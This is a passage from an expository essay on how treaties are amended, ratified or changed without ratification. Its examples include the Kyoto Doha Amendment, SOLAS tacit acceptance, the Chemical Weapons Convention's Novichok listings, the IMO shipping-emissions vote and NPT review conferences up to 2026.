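A summit of world leaders on nuclear security, held in Washington in spring 2016, gave countries a deadline for ratifying, which helped. A summit document listed eight more countries that had ratified, including Pakistan, Kuwait and Serbia, according to The NEWS's *Nuclear materials* (2016). A week later, Nicaragua's ratification brought the total to the required two thirds, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear security agreement to enter into force* reported. Fifty parties to the convention had still not joined the amendment when it took effect. Many have joined since, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* now lists 138 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and India.

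The Doha Amendment was meant to give the Kyoto Protocol a second round of emission targets, for 2013 to 2020. Participating countries were to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to 18 percent below the 1990 level, compared with an average of 5 percent in the first round. But by August 2017 the amendment had only 80 of the 144 acceptances it needed, IISD (2017) reported. Nigeria supplied the 144th on 2 October 2020, hours before the deadline for the amendment to take effect that year, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period its targets covered.

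Fifteen countries accepted the amendment between August 2019 and October 2020, beginning with Zambia and ending with Nigeria. None of them had a target under it, but the rule counted their ratifications the same as those of the European countries that had promised to cut emissions. Governments with nothing to do under an amendment have little reason to oppose it, but also little reason to find time for it in parliament. Tacit acceptance, which treats a government's silence as consent, would remove most delays of this kind.

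The IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy, has waited even longer for an amendment to its founding statute. The amendment would enlarge its Board of Governors, which oversees the agency between annual conferences, from 35 seats to 43. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 of the 120 acceptances needed as of June 2025. Niger and Senegal have since accepted it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*.

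The number of acceptances the amendment needs rises as new members join the IAEA. It needed 116 in 2021, according to an earlier IAEA report. Six more countries had accepted it by mid-2025, but the threshold had risen by four, so the gap had narrowed by only two. Membership growth can't explain the whole delay, though. The agency had about 130 members in 1999, and today's 70 acceptances would fall short of two thirds even of that number.

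The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted the amendment. They may not care, or they may prefer a smaller board on which their own seats count for more. Opposition would be easier to understand here than in the Basel case, because the agency has an unusual rule that an amendment binds all members once two thirds have accepted it (Article XVIII of the statute, as printed in East Germany's Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974). A government that dislikes the larger board can't avoid it by declining to ratify, so its best defence within the agency is to help keep the number of acceptances below two thirds.

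### Ratification as a bargaining tool

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, capped the number of tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each hold. Graef's preferred estimate, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, is that the treaty contributed to the destruction of more than 70,000 pieces of equipment. But the Warsaw Pact had dissolved before the treaty entered into force in November 1992, and NATO later began admitting former Pact members. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted version, which replaced the alliance ceilings with ceilings for individual countries.

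All 30 signatories had to ratify the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia deposited ratifications, according to the agreement's entry in the Dutch Treaty Database. Ukraine completed its domestic procedure but never deposited its ratification.

NATO members had negotiated the new text and did not object to its limits, but they refused to ratify it until Russia kept a promise, made at the same summit, to remove its remaining forces from Moldova and Georgia. A unanimity rule encourages this tactic, since every party can demand concessions in return for ratifying. The demand in this case was reasonable, because the adapted treaty itself allowed foreign forces only with the host country's consent. The tactic still failed. Russia withdrew some equipment and agreed to leave its bases in Georgia, but disputes over the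 breakaway regions in both countries remained.

Meanwhile, the original treaty was becoming more outdated. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia joined NATO in 2004 without belonging to the original treaty, and they could not join the adapted one until it was in force, as the Kyiv Post explains. From Russia's point of view, this left NATO territory on its border with no ceilings. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and left the treaty on 7 November 2023. NATO then announced that its members would suspend the treaty too.

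Russia gave three reasons in its notice of withdrawal: NATO's failure to ratify the adapted text, the alliance's enlargement and, apparently, arms deliveries to Ukraine. Russia was in the middle of an invasion and had many other motives for leaving, so ratification might not have saved the treaty in 2023. The stalled amendment did more obvious damage in 2007, when Russia stopped accepting inspections and providing the detailed data that the treaty required.

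### The test ban treaty and its 44 named states

Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), prohibits every nuclear explosion, including those for peaceful purposes. The treaty cannot enter into force until certain named states have ratified it. Although this is a new treaty, the rule would work the same way for an amendment.

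The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It will take effect 180 days after the last of 44 named countries has ratified it. These are the countries that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear research or power reactors at the time. They included all the states with nuclear weapons and others that could have built them.

Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 7 July 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). The treaty is still not in force because it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia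 revoked its ratification in 2023.

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate voted against the treaty in October 1999, and Russia said in 2023 that it was mirroring the American position. India had objected to the entry-into-force clause during the negotiations because it put pressure on India to join a treaty it had decided to reject. The clause was supposed to reassure the nuclear powers that they would all be bound together, but it has also given each of them a reason to wait for the others.

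The clause is only partly to blame for the treaty's failure. If any 44 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have entered into force long ago and bound Britain and France, but it would not have bound the United States, China or India. Most of the other parties have no nuclear weapons to test, and nearly all of them had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any.

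Russia's reversal also showed how little protection a ratification offers before a treaty enters into force. Once the test ban is in force, a party that wants to leave must give six months' notice and explain what extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026). Russia could revoke its ratification without doing either.

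### Acting before an amendment is in force

Governments willing to accept an amendment don't always have to wait for the others to ratify it. They can apply it provisionally, as they can a new treaty, if its text allows this or the negotiating states otherwise agree. Provisional application creates legal duties while it lasts.

The parties to the original treaty on conventional forces in Europe applied it provisionally from July 1992 while they waited for the last ratifications, and it entered into force fully four months later. In June 2007 Russia asked for the adapted treaty to enter into force or at least to apply temporarily. Graef reports that the other parties did not agree. If NATO members had applied the adapted treaty while still refusing to ratify it, they would have lost their leverage over the forces in Moldova and Georgia.

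The parties to the Kyoto Protocol planned for delay when they adopted the Doha Amendment. They allowed governments to apply it provisionally, and decided that governments that chose not to would still carry out their commitments from January 2013 in line with their own laws. The targets therefore guided policy in Europe for years before they became binding, and the amendment's late entry into force mattered less than it might seem.

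Some governments are wary of provisional application because it can commit them before their parliaments have agreed. The best-known example is the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects foreign investment in energy. Russia signed it and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ruled that the treaty had bound Russia anyway, and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to the former owners of the oil company Yukos.

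A government can also comply with an amendment without being legally bound by it. By 2011, eight years before the Basel ban entered into force, 33 of the 41 developed countries it covered had already put it into practice, according to The Maritime Executive. The EU had banned the exports in its own law, as EU Monitor notes. Much of the amendment's practical benefit therefore came before it was legally binding. The countries that had done nothing were mostly the ones for which a binding rule would have made a difference.

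Voluntary restraint has gone furthest in nuclear testing. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, and only North Korea has tested since 1998. The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is already operating (CTBTO, 2026). It can detect a suspicious explosion, but inspectors can't visit the site until the treaty is in force.

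The United States stopped testing in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty doesn't fully explain this restraint. The restraint isn't secure either, since the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing in late 2025. As signatories they still have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but neither would have to give six months' notice before a test.

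## Changes that take effect without ratification

Shipping regulators faced the same problem of slow ratification in the 1960s. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets rules for matters such as fire protection, lifeboats and radio equipment. Amendments to the 1960 version needed formal acceptance by two thirds of the parties. Governments adopted six sets between 1966 and 1973, and none of them received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. (The International Maritime Organization, or IMO, is the UN agency in which governments negotiate shipping rules.)

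In 1974 governments put all six sets into a new convention. They also adopted a rule of tacit acceptance for later technical changes, under which silence counts as consent.

### How SOLAS treats silence as consent

Article VIII of the 1974 convention, reprinted in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, sets out the steps.

1. A government proposes an amendment, and IMO circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
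2. The committee adopts it by two thirds of the parties present and voting. At least a third of all the parties must be present.
3. The parties then have two years to object. The committee can choose a different period, but it can't go below one year.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the objection period ends.

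Amendments therefore take at least 18 months to go from adoption to legal force. According to IMO, they now generally take 18 to 24 months. One set adopted on 20 May 2004 took effect on 1 July 2006.

Suppose the treaty has 150 parties, of which 40 want an amendment, 15 oppose it and 95 have no view. Under the old rule, the amendment would need 100 acceptances and might never get them. Under the new rule, if only the 55 interested governments vote, the amendment passes by 40 to 15. Blocking it would take 51 objections, so unless the 15 opponents own half the world's fleet, the amendment binds the other 135 parties, including the 95 that never expressed an opinion.

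The tonnage test protects the large shipping registers, much as the consumption test in the original Montreal Protocol protected the largest users of CFCs. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's tonnage, so they could block an amendment with a little support from other states.

An amendment that takes effect does not bind a party that objected to it, but the other parties may then refuse to recognise that party's ship safety certificates on the matters the amendment covers. Since ships need those certificates to trade, a government that opts out may cause its own shipowners more trouble than the new rule would. A party that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, and the others must still honour its certificates. Rosendorff and Milner use their model to recommend a similar temporary escape, but one limited by a penalty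 for using it instead of by a deadline.

The procedure covers only the technical chapters. Changes to the convention's articles, or to the first chapter of its annex, still need acceptance by two thirds of the parties and bind only those that accept. Amendments to the rules on ship structure normally apply only to ships built after the amendments take effect, which gives the owners of existing ships less reason to lobby against them.

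### Adding Novichoks to the chemical weapons lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, contains three lists of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1, the strictest, is for chemicals with few uses except as weapons. The parties can change the lists by a simplified procedure. Unlike under SOLAS, a single objection stops a change from taking effect automatically, and a party can't opt out of a change once it has been approved.

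After a party proposes a change, the treaty's 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation. If no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If any party does, the annual conference of all the parties decides. The conference tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote, so one government can delay a change but can't veto it.

The parties had never changed the lists before 2018. In March of that year, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. A woman in a nearby town later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle containing the same kind of poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

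Novichoks were not on the lists. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations, partly because they feared teaching others how to make them.

In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia followed in November with a package of five items, one of which covered nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War. According to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), the council recommended the Western proposal in January 2019, though Russia dissociated itself from the consensus, and rejected the Russian package in February. On 9 April Russia objected to the recommendation and Burundi objected to the rejection.

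Both proposals therefore went to the conference. The treaty's technical staff had said that Russia's fifth item did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and Russia dropped it. The conference adopted everything else by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect for all parties on 7 June 2020, according to a note by the treaty's implementing body, OPCW (2019).

That was about twenty months after the first proposal. Without Russia's objection, the Western proposal could have taken effect around October 2019. The objection delayed it by roughly eight months and gave Russia time to save most of its own package.

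Novichok attacks were already illegal before the new listings, because the convention bans any use of a toxic chemical to harm people, whether or not the chemical is listed. Listing added duties to declare work on these substances and to accept inspections. The value of having a general ban as well as a list soon became clear. In August 2020, just over two months after the changes took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent that was not on the lists. Kelle notes that its structure combined features of several of the chemicals that the parties had just added.

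### Opting out of health and whaling rules

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations govern how countries report and respond to disease outbreaks. An amendment binds every member that does not reject it or enter a reservation by a deadline. Unlike under SOLAS, no number of rejections stops an amendment from taking effect for the other members.

In June 2024 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations that created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". Governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, which took effect on 19 September 2025, according to South Centre (2025), a research organisation set up by developing countries. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, cannot take effect until enough countries ratify it.

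The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July, a day before the deadline, according to a summary of Reuters reporting in ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules* (2025). It had joined the consensus in 2024 under the previous administration. The new administration was already leaving the World Health Organization, but the amended rules would still have bound the United States if it had not objected. A long objection period gives governments time to consult, but it also increases the chance that a different government will make the final decision.

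Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had a later deadline because they had rejected a 2022 amendment that shortened the timetable for future changes. They kept the old timetable, so the 2024 amendments could not bind them until September 2026.

An opt-out weakens a rule more when the states that use it are the ones whose behaviour the rule is meant to change. The whaling convention of 1946 keeps its catch limits in a schedule that members can amend by a three-quarters majority. A member that objects to an amendment within 90 days is exempt from it, and the others get extra time to object. In 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected.

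Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan did too, after the United States threatened to cut its access to fish in American waters, but it kept killing whales under the convention's exception for scientific research. Norway kept its objection, so it may lawfully hunt minke whales commercially, and it has done so since 1993. The 90-day deadline also proved less strict than it looked. Iceland missed it, but left the convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium.

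These exemptions left some of the most determined whaling countries free to continue. But a rule that bound every member, like an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, might have driven those countries out of the organisation in the 1980s. The objection procedure kept Norway in, and American pressure on Japan worked partly because most other members had accepted the ban.

The moratorium has also proved hard to undo. Members were supposed to review it by 1990, but setting new commercial catch limits takes another three-quarters majority, which the whaling countries have never had.

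### The vote on shipping emissions

Shipping regulators have used tacit acceptance for half a century, mostly for uncontroversial changes. In 2025 they tried to use it for one of their most ambitious rules yet, the net-zero framework. The framework would require ships of over 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce more than 85 percent of the sector's emissions, to use fuels that cause lower greenhouse gas emissions. The emissions limits would tighten every year, and ships that missed them would have to make up the difference, for example by paying into a fund.

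Governments drafted the framework as an amendment to Annex VI of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. The annex has 108 parties, and IMO explains that adoption takes two thirds of those present and voting. The parties then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of them object, or if the objectors have half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends. IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 and planned to adopt it that October, which would have brought it into force in 2027.

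By October the United States was campaigning against the framework. It called the measure a "global carbon tax" and threatened supporters with port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs, according to Wittels (2025), in *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change*. At the meeting it also proposed replacing tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, so that governments would have to opt in after the vote. BIMCO, an association of shipping companies, reports in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that many governments supported the idea and others insisted on the usual procedure. It says the meeting nearly voted on the question, but Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn first.

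The motion to postpone the decision for a year passed by 57 to 49, The Maritime Executive reported. If the same 106 countries had voted on adoption, supporters would have needed 71 votes, 22 more than the number that opposed the delay. The vote suggests that supporters could not count on winning, though it doesn't show that the framework would have failed, because some of the 57 had not declared a position on it.

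The United States could have let the framework pass and then opted out. Opting out would have given it limited protection, because MARPOL's parties must not treat ships from countries outside a rule more favourably than their own ships. An American ship calling at Rotterdam would still have had to meet the port's requirements. Opponents therefore had a strong reason to stop the framework before adoption.

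A year later, supporters were in no better position. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that talks in early September 2026 left the framework largely intact despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers. In November, however, a working group ended without an agreed text. *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reports that several delegations argued that Annex VI could not contain compulsory payments. On 30 November, IMO reassigned the day reserved for the vote to further negotiation.

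That meeting ended on 4 December with an outline for a new legal text, which governments will negotiate in April 2027. According to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026), the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. The outline is also weaker than the framework, as Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains. It replaces the framework's two tiers of emission limits with a single tier that would split in two at an unspecified later date. Companies that miss the limits could invest in cleaner shipping projects, and perhaps profit from them, instead of paying into the fund.

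Most countries still supported the framework's core design, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. According to Gao, Dominguez said that forcing a decision at the cost of unity could complicate the later work of writing guidelines and verifying compliance. Tonga objected that the outline only postponed the main disputes to the next session, where they might be impossible to resolve.

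Tacit acceptance would have limited the wait after adoption to sixteen months. The framework has already been delayed longer than that before adoption, because the procedure doesn't help supporters win a two-thirds majority. It may even have made that majority harder to win, because governments that don't object are bound, so a reluctant one can't vote for a rule and then quietly fail to ratify it.

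### Commissions between two rivals

Neither party to a two-party treaty can outvote the other, but they can still agree on small changes without ratifying each one. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited each side's defences against long-range missiles. They created a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both governments met privately, usually twice a year. The commission worked out procedures for dismantling surplus equipment, and in 1978 and 1985 it agreed on more detailed rules about testing.

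The commission handled technical questions fairly well, but it could not settle a serious accusation. In 1983 the United States raised the matter of a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, a location the treaty did not allow. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. It admitted the violation only in 1989, when relations had improved.

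In the 1990s the commission took on the larger task of distinguishing the missile defences the treaty restricted from those it did not. The treaty did not restrict defences against shorter-range missiles, but new systems were making the two kinds difficult to tell apart. After almost four years of talks, the parties signed agreements in September 1997 that set criteria for telling them apart. For example, the agreements would allow a system with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second if its makers did not test it against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range of more than 3,500 kilometres.

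Congress did not accept this as a technical detail. It had already passed a law that no substantive change to the treaty would bind the United States without the Senate's consent. President Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate, where many members wanted fewer limits on missile defence. The agreements had not taken effect when the United States left the treaty in 2002.

Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the Bilateral Consultative Commission could change the protocol and annexes without ratification, provided that the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". The protocol and annexes contained the detailed rules on inspections and data. Changes that did affect substantive rights or obligations needed an ordinary amendment. The two governments also used the commission to agree each year on exchanging flight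 data from missile tests.

Two governments that distrust each other can use a commission like this to keep definitions and inspection methods up to date, because neither risks being outvoted. But either can block any change, or stop the work by refusing to meet. Russia called off a session planned for Cairo in November 2022, three months before it suspended its participation in the treaty.

### Whether legislatures lose their say

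The main objection to all these procedures is that they let officials create obligations that no legislature has approved. An American court considered a version of this problem in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a case about the Montreal Protocol's exemptions for methyl bromide.

The parties had agreed how much of the pesticide the United States could use for critical purposes in 2005, and had said that users should draw on existing stocks before companies made more. NRDC argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken these conditions by allowing too much new production. Congress had told the agency to grant exemptions only to the extent consistent with the protocol, which NRDC took to include the parties' later decisions.

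The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. It held that the decisions were international political commitments that American courts could not enforce. If they were law, the court reasoned, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, and neither Congress nor the Senate would have approved the results. The court said this would raise serious constitutional questions, so it read the statute and the treaty to avoid them.

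The case concerned a decision about exemptions, so it did not settle whether an adjustment to the protocol's limits would bind American companies. Congress had dealt with adjustments separately in the Clean Air Act, which requires the agency to speed up the domestic phase-out of a chemical if the parties modify the protocol to require a faster one. American companies are then subject to a regulation that an American agency has issued under a statute Congress can repeal.

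This is one reply to the objection. A legislature can decide in advance which international changes its own agencies must carry out, just as it lets those agencies write technical rules at home. It can also refuse, as Congress did in the law on the ABM Treaty. The drawback is that international and domestic law may then differ. The ruling protected Congress, but it also meant that no American court would stop the United States from disregarding a decision of the parties.

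A second reply is that legislatures accepted the procedure along with the treaty. This is persuasive when the treaty limits what can change. SOLAS, for example, protects its articles from such changes, and New START excluded substantive obligations. The reply is less persuasive when the power is open-ended, which was President Reagan's complaint about the seabed mining rules in 1982.

Opt-outs offer further protection because a parliament that dislikes a change can press its government to object before the deadline. But ministers decide whether to object, and they can bind the country by doing nothing. A parliament that wants a real say needs a domestic rule requiring ministers to submit each change to it while there is still time to object.

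None of these replies fully answers the critics of the net-zero framework. The parliaments that accepted Annex VI were approving controls on air pollution from ships, and few can have expected the annex to create a fund that might collect very large sums from shipowners. According to BIMCO, IMO's lawyers advised that the parties could put such a measure in the annex, but that does not settle whether parliaments had agreed to it. Explicit acceptance would have given parliaments a say, but BIMCO expected that it would also have left the date of entry into force uncertain, and that some requirements might have fallen due before they were legally binding.

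## Review conferences and agreed interpretations in nuclear and biological arms control

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states, and Article VI obliges them to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The other parties accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has no tacit acceptance procedure and no commission that can revise its details, and its text has never changed, so governments have tried to strengthen it through what they agree at its review conferences.

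### Why nobody has amended the NPT

Under Article VIII of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a third of the parties can call a conference to consider an amendment. A majority of all the parties, currently 96, must then vote for it, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal circulates. The amendment takes effect only after a majority that includes the same states has ratified it, and it binds only the parties that ratify.

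The board has 35 seats. The five nuclear-weapon states usually hold seats, as does India, which is not a party to the NPT. An amendment therefore needs the consent of roughly 34 particular governments. If the long-delayed enlargement of the board to 43 seats ever takes effect, more governments will have a veto.

Article VIII also provides for review conferences, which the parties have held about every five years. The conferences are meant to check that the treaty's aims "are being realised", and have no power to change its text. Their rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance as a last resort, but the parties have always relied on consensus for final documents.

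| Conference | Agreed review document? | Main result or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | General support for the treaty |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament, especially a nuclear test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | Support for the treaty, with disagreement on a test ban recorded |
| 1990 | No | A nuclear test ban |
| 1995 | No | Separate decisions, including indefinite extension |
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen steps towards disarmament |
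| 2005 | No | The agenda and the status of earlier promises |
| 2010 | Yes | A plan of 64 actions |
| 2015 | No | A proposed conference on the Middle East |
| 2022 | No | A Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation |
| 2026 | No | Iran |

The parties tightened inspections in a different way. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. More than 140 states have brought an agreement based on it into force since 1997. But each state chooses whether to sign one, and the 2010 conference only encouraged states without one to do so.

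### The bargain of 1995

The NPT's initial 25-year term ended in 1995. Article X required the parties to decide, by majority, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Indonesia and several other states without nuclear weapons wanted renewable 25-year terms. Koremenos's work on expiry dates suggests that such terms would have given them regular opportunities to press for disarmament.

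More than 100 parties backed a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension, enough to win a vote. But a vote would have recorded how many states opposed making the treaty permanent, so the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, assembled a package that the parties adopted without a vote. It consisted of three decisions and a resolution. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) points out that this format was much simpler than what most later conferences attempted.

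One decision extended the treaty indefinitely. Another strengthened the review process, partly by adding preparatory meetings in the years before each conference. A third set out principles and objectives, including completing a test ban treaty by 1996. The resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

In 1995, the states without nuclear weapons agreed to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. They gave up their chance to bargain over its renewal in return for promises that other governments had to keep later. Negotiators finished the promised test ban treaty on time, in 1996, but it is still not in force. The zone free of weapons of mass destruction that the 1995 conference called for in the Middle East has not been established. Many governments insist that the indefinite extension did not entitle the five recognized nuclear-weapon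 states to keep their nuclear weapons indefinitely.

### The promises of 2000 and 2010

In 2000 the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Other steps called for the test ban treaty to enter into force, for negotiations to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons, and for the United States and Russia to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

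The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, under a new government that said it no longer supported all thirteen steps. At the 2005 conference, American diplomats resisted references to the promises of 2000, while Egypt and others insisted on them. Delegates spent more than half of the four weeks arguing about the agenda and the programme of work, and agreed on nothing of substance.

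The 2010 conference went better, and the parties adopted 64 actions: 22 on disarmament, 24 on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and 18 on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Most of the disarmament actions had no deadline. One firm date was for a 2012 conference on the proposed zone in the Middle East, but the organisers postponed it and it never took place.

That failure carried over into the next review in 2015, when the United States blocked consensus over a new proposal for a conference on the zone (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Both disputes concerned regional conflicts that the parties could not have settled by rewording a document about the NPT.

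### The 2026 conference

The eleventh NPT review conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026. New START had expired in February, which left the American and Russian nuclear arsenals without agreed limits. Also in February, the United States and Israel had attacked Iran for the second time in less than a year.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to avoid a rush at the end by circulating a draft in the second week and following it with four revisions. In 2022 delegates had not seen a comparable draft until the final week. Elbahtimy tracked the changes as they appeared in *The Clock Ticks Down*, *One Day To Go* (2026) and *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026).

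| Draft | Date | Length | Notable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6 May | 107 paragraphs | – |
| First revision | 13 May | 14 pages, one more than the first draft | Took in some of the parties' suggestions |
| Second revision | 17 May | 112 paragraphs | Slightly longer, with the same structure |
| Third revision | 21 May | 52 paragraphs | Dropped New START and human control of nuclear weapons; took a harder line on Iran |
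| Fourth revision | 22 May | 8 pages | Dropped North Korea, the Zaporizhzhia plant and the stationing of nuclear weapons on allies' territory |

On the Monday of the last week, Viet invited comments on the second revision paragraph by paragraph. After two full sessions, the delegates had not finished the preamble. Elbahtimy explains that this method prevents the trades that consensus depends on. A government that cares most about inspections may accept weak wording there only if it gains something on disarmament, but it can't make that trade while everyone is discussing a single paragraph. The talks then continued in private.

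The cuts removed most of the new commitments by the nuclear-weapon states. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five states worked together to take out specific commitments. The first draft included the principle that indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession, and language on never using nuclear weapons first. Neither was in the last version, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The second revision had called for humans to keep control of nuclear weapons at all times and for measures to limit the risks from AI. The last version replaced this with a general reference to discussing "emerging technologies".

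The other parties overcame American opposition on one point and kept a paragraph that urged the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the test ban treaty and maintain their moratoriums on testing.

By the last day, the most contentious sentence stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it. The IAEA's board had found that Iran was not complying with its inspection agreement, and many other governments wanted the document to address this. Iran refused to be named and objected that Viet had dropped earlier language condemning the attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection.

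Viet could have put the text to the conference and made one side object in public. He chose not to, and said afterwards that he wanted to remain neutral. The conference therefore ended on 22 May without a formal objection. The American delegate blamed Iran and said that the United States would have joined a consensus on the last draft.

Iran was probably not the only obstacle. European states, Japan and South Korea were unhappy about the deletions on Ukraine and North Korea, which Russia had apparently sought. Elbahtimy also found that many of the treaty's usual supporters no longer cared much whether the conference adopted such a weak text.

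The draft's most practical reform would have required the nuclear-weapon states to answer questions about how they were carrying out the treaty. In the third revision, each of the five would have had a session at every review conference, and other parties would have sent written questions in advance. The last draft limited this to the next five-year cycle, moved it into a "private plenary" and dropped the interactive discussion.

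On the final evening, the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process separately. Russia, China and Iran blocked the proposal, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). China's delegate objected to picking out one part of a package. A Dutch proposal to hold the next conference a year early also failed. The parties agreed only on the dates of their next meetings, the last of which is a review conference in 2031.

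### A ban that needs no list

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Article I prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping any biological agent or toxin, whatever its origin, in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Because this ban depends on purpose, the parties do not have to keep updating a list of banned agents. Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes.

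Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, a laboratory may keep a small sample of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government may not produce a tonne of it to fill bombs. The rule also covers organisms that did not exist when the convention was signed in 1972, a year before scientists first genetically engineered bacteria. In August 2026 the chair of a working group on the convention pointed to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Article I would already prohibit making such a virus as a weapon. The general ban in the chemical weapons treaty covers new nerve agents in the same way.

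The disadvantage is that purpose is hard to observe. A fermenter can produce vaccine one month and a weapon the next, and a government can describe suspicious research as defensive. The Soviet Union, one of the states responsible for the treaty's official records, ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after joining. The convention's wording was broad enough to make the whole programme illegal, but the convention has no inspectors, so other governments had no reliable way to discover it.

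### How agreed readings acquire legal weight

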